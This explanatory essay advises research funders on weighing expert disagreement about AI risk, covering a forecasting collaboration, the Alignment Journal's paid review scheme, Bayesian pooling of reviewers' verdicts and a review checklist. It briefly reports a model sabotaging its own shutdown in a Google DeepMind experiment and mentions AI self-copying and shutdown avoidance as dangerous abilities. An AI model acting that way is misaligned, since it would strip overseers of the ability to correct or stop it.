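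The institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism community. For eight weeks in April and May 2023 they read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

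| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate of catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| When AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
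| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups barely converged, and even the concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since participants put in many hours and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups largely agreed on whether very capable AI would arrive this century. They disagreed about how long it would take AI to become far more capable than people at everything, how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

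These disagreements came from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help forecast the future and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system. Machine learning researchers and alignment theorists disagree in much the same way.

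The participants found some questions whose answers would change their views. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

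The institute gives an example of how a useful question works. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a particular reassuring event by 2030. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. These figures fit together, because

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

A funder can ask any expert for these numbers. If they don't average out to the expert's current estimate, the expert hasn't yet worked out what the evidence would mean.

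This was a hard case for debate. The institute picked people because they disagreed strongly, gave them a question about the whole century, and had no comparison group. Only two of the sceptics were domain experts, so the result is indirect evidence about machine learning researchers. A narrower question can be much easier to settle, as when one experiment at Google DeepMind largely explained why a model had sabotaged its shutdown.

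An adversarial collaboration takes a lot of time for what a funder learns from it. If the medians are close to the averages, the participants spent about 11 × 80 + 11 × 31 ≈ 1,200 hours, not counting the organisers' time. In a discussion of *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, one participant recalled that an earlier contest for such collaborations took a lot of work to coordinate and that many teams dropped out.

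Mapping a disagreement is cheaper than organising eight weeks of debate. *Why They Disagree (2025)* describes a computer analysis of arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast. Like the institute, its researchers concluded that the two sides differ mainly in what they expect to happen and why, and much less in their moral values. They were promoting their own method, but their agreement with the institute is encouraging for a reader who can't organise such a long debate. If the analysis finds a disagreement that an affordable experiment could settle, a funder would do better to pay for the experiment than for more discussion.

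### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to organise expert review for this kind of work. Its founders think existing venues leave a gap. Traditional journals are slow and often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences publish some strong safety work but overvalue short-term performance gains. Work posted on forums often gets no deep expert review unless it is among the most popular.

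The founders planned to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. Under one proposed formula, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, $100 for each week before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, two weeks early and with the summary, would earn

2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500.

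They considered about $3,000 a paper reasonable for reviews, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They had already tried cheaper reviews with ILIAD, the conference where Wentworth met many of the theorists he praises. ILIAD (2025) published nine papers in the first issue of its proceedings, and reviews for a later issue cost about $850 a paper.

The founders acknowledge that paying reviewers creates its own problems. Reviewers may quarrel over whether their work was excellent, and editors may favour friends. Outsiders may see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some good reviewers can't accept payment, including most staff at the UK's AI Security Institute.

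The public summary, which the founders first called a reviewer abstract, is the most useful feature for a funder. In one to three paragraphs, a reviewer describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. Conferences often reduce all of this to an acceptance or a rejection. But authors who can't agree with the reviewer on the wording may withdraw the paper, so the harshest summaries may never appear.

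Attribution has a similar gap. Reviewers stay anonymous during the process, and the journal publishes their names by default only if it accepts the paper, so readers will be able to check a reviewer's record only on accepted papers. The founders admit that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out.

To find suitable reviewers, the journal announces papers under review and lets researchers nominate themselves. These volunteers are likely to read carefully because the subject interests them, but for the same reason they may already be sympathetic to it. Editors will usually invite at most one of the reviewers an author suggests.

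The Alignment Journal has eight senior editors, including Benjamin Van Roy, a reinforcement learning researcher at Stanford and Google DeepMind, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI. Its advisers include Christiano and Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI. They are an unusually varied group, but most already work on alignment, and much of the journal's money comes from funds that support AI safety. The founders hope to balance this by recruiting reviewers from neighbouring disciplines.

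The journal publishes claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". It rejects benchmark papers, tests of models that bring no theoretical advance, and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Machine learning conferences select for nearly the opposite. An experimental paper's absence from the journal is therefore no evidence about its quality, and a theorem's absence from ICML is only weak evidence.

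*The Alignment Journal* began by inviting selected papers, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced there that anyone could submit. Once submissions were open, its home page listed four papers under review, with 3 of their 9 reviewer places filled. Two of the three reviewers were on a survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, and the three papers built around mathematical results had one reviewer between them. Those papers may have been listed only recently, but if the places stay empty, the journal will have the same shortage that Open Philanthropy faced in 2016.

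### Position papers at conferences

An alignment argument with no theorem or experiment can also go to a machine learning conference as a position paper. ICML opened a track for these in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Reviewers are supposed to judge how well the authors argue for their view, even if the reviewers disagree with it.

ICML does accept alignment arguments. In 2024 it accepted a paper in which Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, when they train models on conflicting human ratings. In 2025 it accepted a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of the future little by little as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. Conitzer now advises the Alignment Journal, and Kulveit is one of its senior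 editors.

The paper by Kulveit and colleagues shows that a conference track can accept an explicit argument about existential risk. Two examples aren't enough to tell how often reviewers reject such arguments, though, and acceptance rates for alignment papers in these tracks don't seem to be published. Both papers also draw on economics and political thought, which many machine learning researchers find easier to follow than agent foundations. Acceptance also helps an author by satisfying arXiv's rule on position papers.

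A conference reviewer may not be an expert on the argument a paper makes. ICLR's submissions rose from 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027, by STOC's count, so its organisers need a very large number of reviewers at once. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave this kind of pressure as a reason for dropping its single annual deadline in October. When it had to assign all its reviewers at the same time, it chose them by availability and not necessarily by expertise. A position paper may therefore be rejected because a reviewer had a good counterargument or because the reviewer was available but not an expert, and a funder can only find out which by reading the written review.

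### Combining several verdicts

Suppose a funder starts at even odds that a programme is valuable, and reviewers turn down worthless programmes three times as often as valuable ones. One negative review changes the odds from 1:1 to 1:3, which is a 25% chance that the programme is valuable. A second, independent negative review changes them to 1:9, or 10%. After n independent negative reviews, the chance is

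1/(1 + 3ⁿ).

Suppose a funder thinks a research programme has a 50% chance of being good, and reviewers are three times as likely to reject a bad programme as a good one. One rejection lowers the chance to 25%, and ten independent rejections would lower it to about 1 in 59,000. But if all ten reviewers rejected the programme because its papers appear on a web forum, the funder has only one piece of evidence, and the chance is still 25%.

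Most groups of reviewers are somewhere in between. Suppose they turn down 90% of worthless programmes and 30% of valuable ones, and that the second reviewer has a 50% chance of copying the first one's verdict. After one negative review, the probability of another is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the programme is worthless and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is valuable. The second review multiplies the odds against the programme by only 0.95/0.65, or about 1.5, and the chance that it is valuable falls to 19%, compared with 10% if the reviews were independent.

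The Forecasting Research Institute found signs that people's views on AI risk depend on those of their peers. For both groups it studied, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds. The institute thinks participants mostly expected their peers to respond to new information, which would be a sensible reason to follow them. Even so, a funder who hears from ten people in such a group has far fewer than ten independent opinions. Several reports from similar language models also provide far fewer independent opinions than their number suggests.

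A funder also needs to know how often a reviewer approves programmes overall. With the figures above, reviewers approve 70% of valuable programmes and 10% of worthless ones, so a positive review counts seven to one in favour of a programme and a negative review counts three to one against. Starting from even odds, one positive and one negative independent review together leave odds of 7:3, or a 70% chance that the programme is valuable. More generous reviewers might approve 80% of valuable programmes and 40% of worthless ones. Their negative reviews still count three to one against, but their positive reviews count only two to one in favour, so the same pair of verdicts leaves a 40% chance that the programme is valuable.

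Most single reviewers' verdicts probably shouldn't count as three-to-one evidence, since even whole NeurIPS committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers they both judged. A reviewer who finds an error that others can confirm deserves far more weight than that. A correct counterexample refutes a theorem even if nine other reviews are favourable, though the research programme may survive without that theorem.

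Funders therefore do better to count reasons than reviewers. If two reviewers separately find the same gap in a proof, the gap is almost certainly real, but the funder still has only one reason to doubt the programme. The funder has two reasons if one reviewer finds the gap and the other shows that the theorem wouldn't apply to trained networks anyway.

### A checklist

With one hour, a reader who has come across a confident verdict can do the following:

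1. Write down exactly which claim the critic rejects, and whether it is a theorem, an experiment, a conceptual argument, a forecast or a case for a whole programme (5 minutes).
2. Find out whether the critic has read the work, has the skills to judge that claim, and names a step that fails (10 minutes).
3. Read that step in the original. If it is mathematical, ask a language model to check it as well (25 minutes).
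4. Look for a reply from the author or a defender (10 minutes).
5. Decide how far to move. If the critic gave no reason that anyone can check, move only a little, and don't move again when other people repeat the verdict (10 minutes).

A funder with three months can arrange a proper review:

1. In weeks 1 and 2, list the programme's claims with its authors, including the steps that connect them. Have the authors explain the main ones on a call, and repeat each explanation back to them.
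2. In weeks 3 and 4, recruit two reviewers for each important claim. Take at most one from the authors' suggestions, and try to include someone who knows the work well and doubts it. Ask the authors to predict the reviews.
3. In weeks 5 to 8, pay the reviewers to write separate reports before they talk to each other. Ask them to mark the claims they can't judge.
4. In weeks 9 and 10, send the reports to the authors, and pay the reviewers to say which of their objections survive the reply.
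5. In week 11, bring together the two people who disagree most and ask each of them what result would change their mind. If a small experiment could produce that result, consider paying for it before deciding on the full grant.
6. In week 12, group the remaining objections by reason, estimate the chance that the programme is valuable, and record the estimate with a date so that somebody can check it later.
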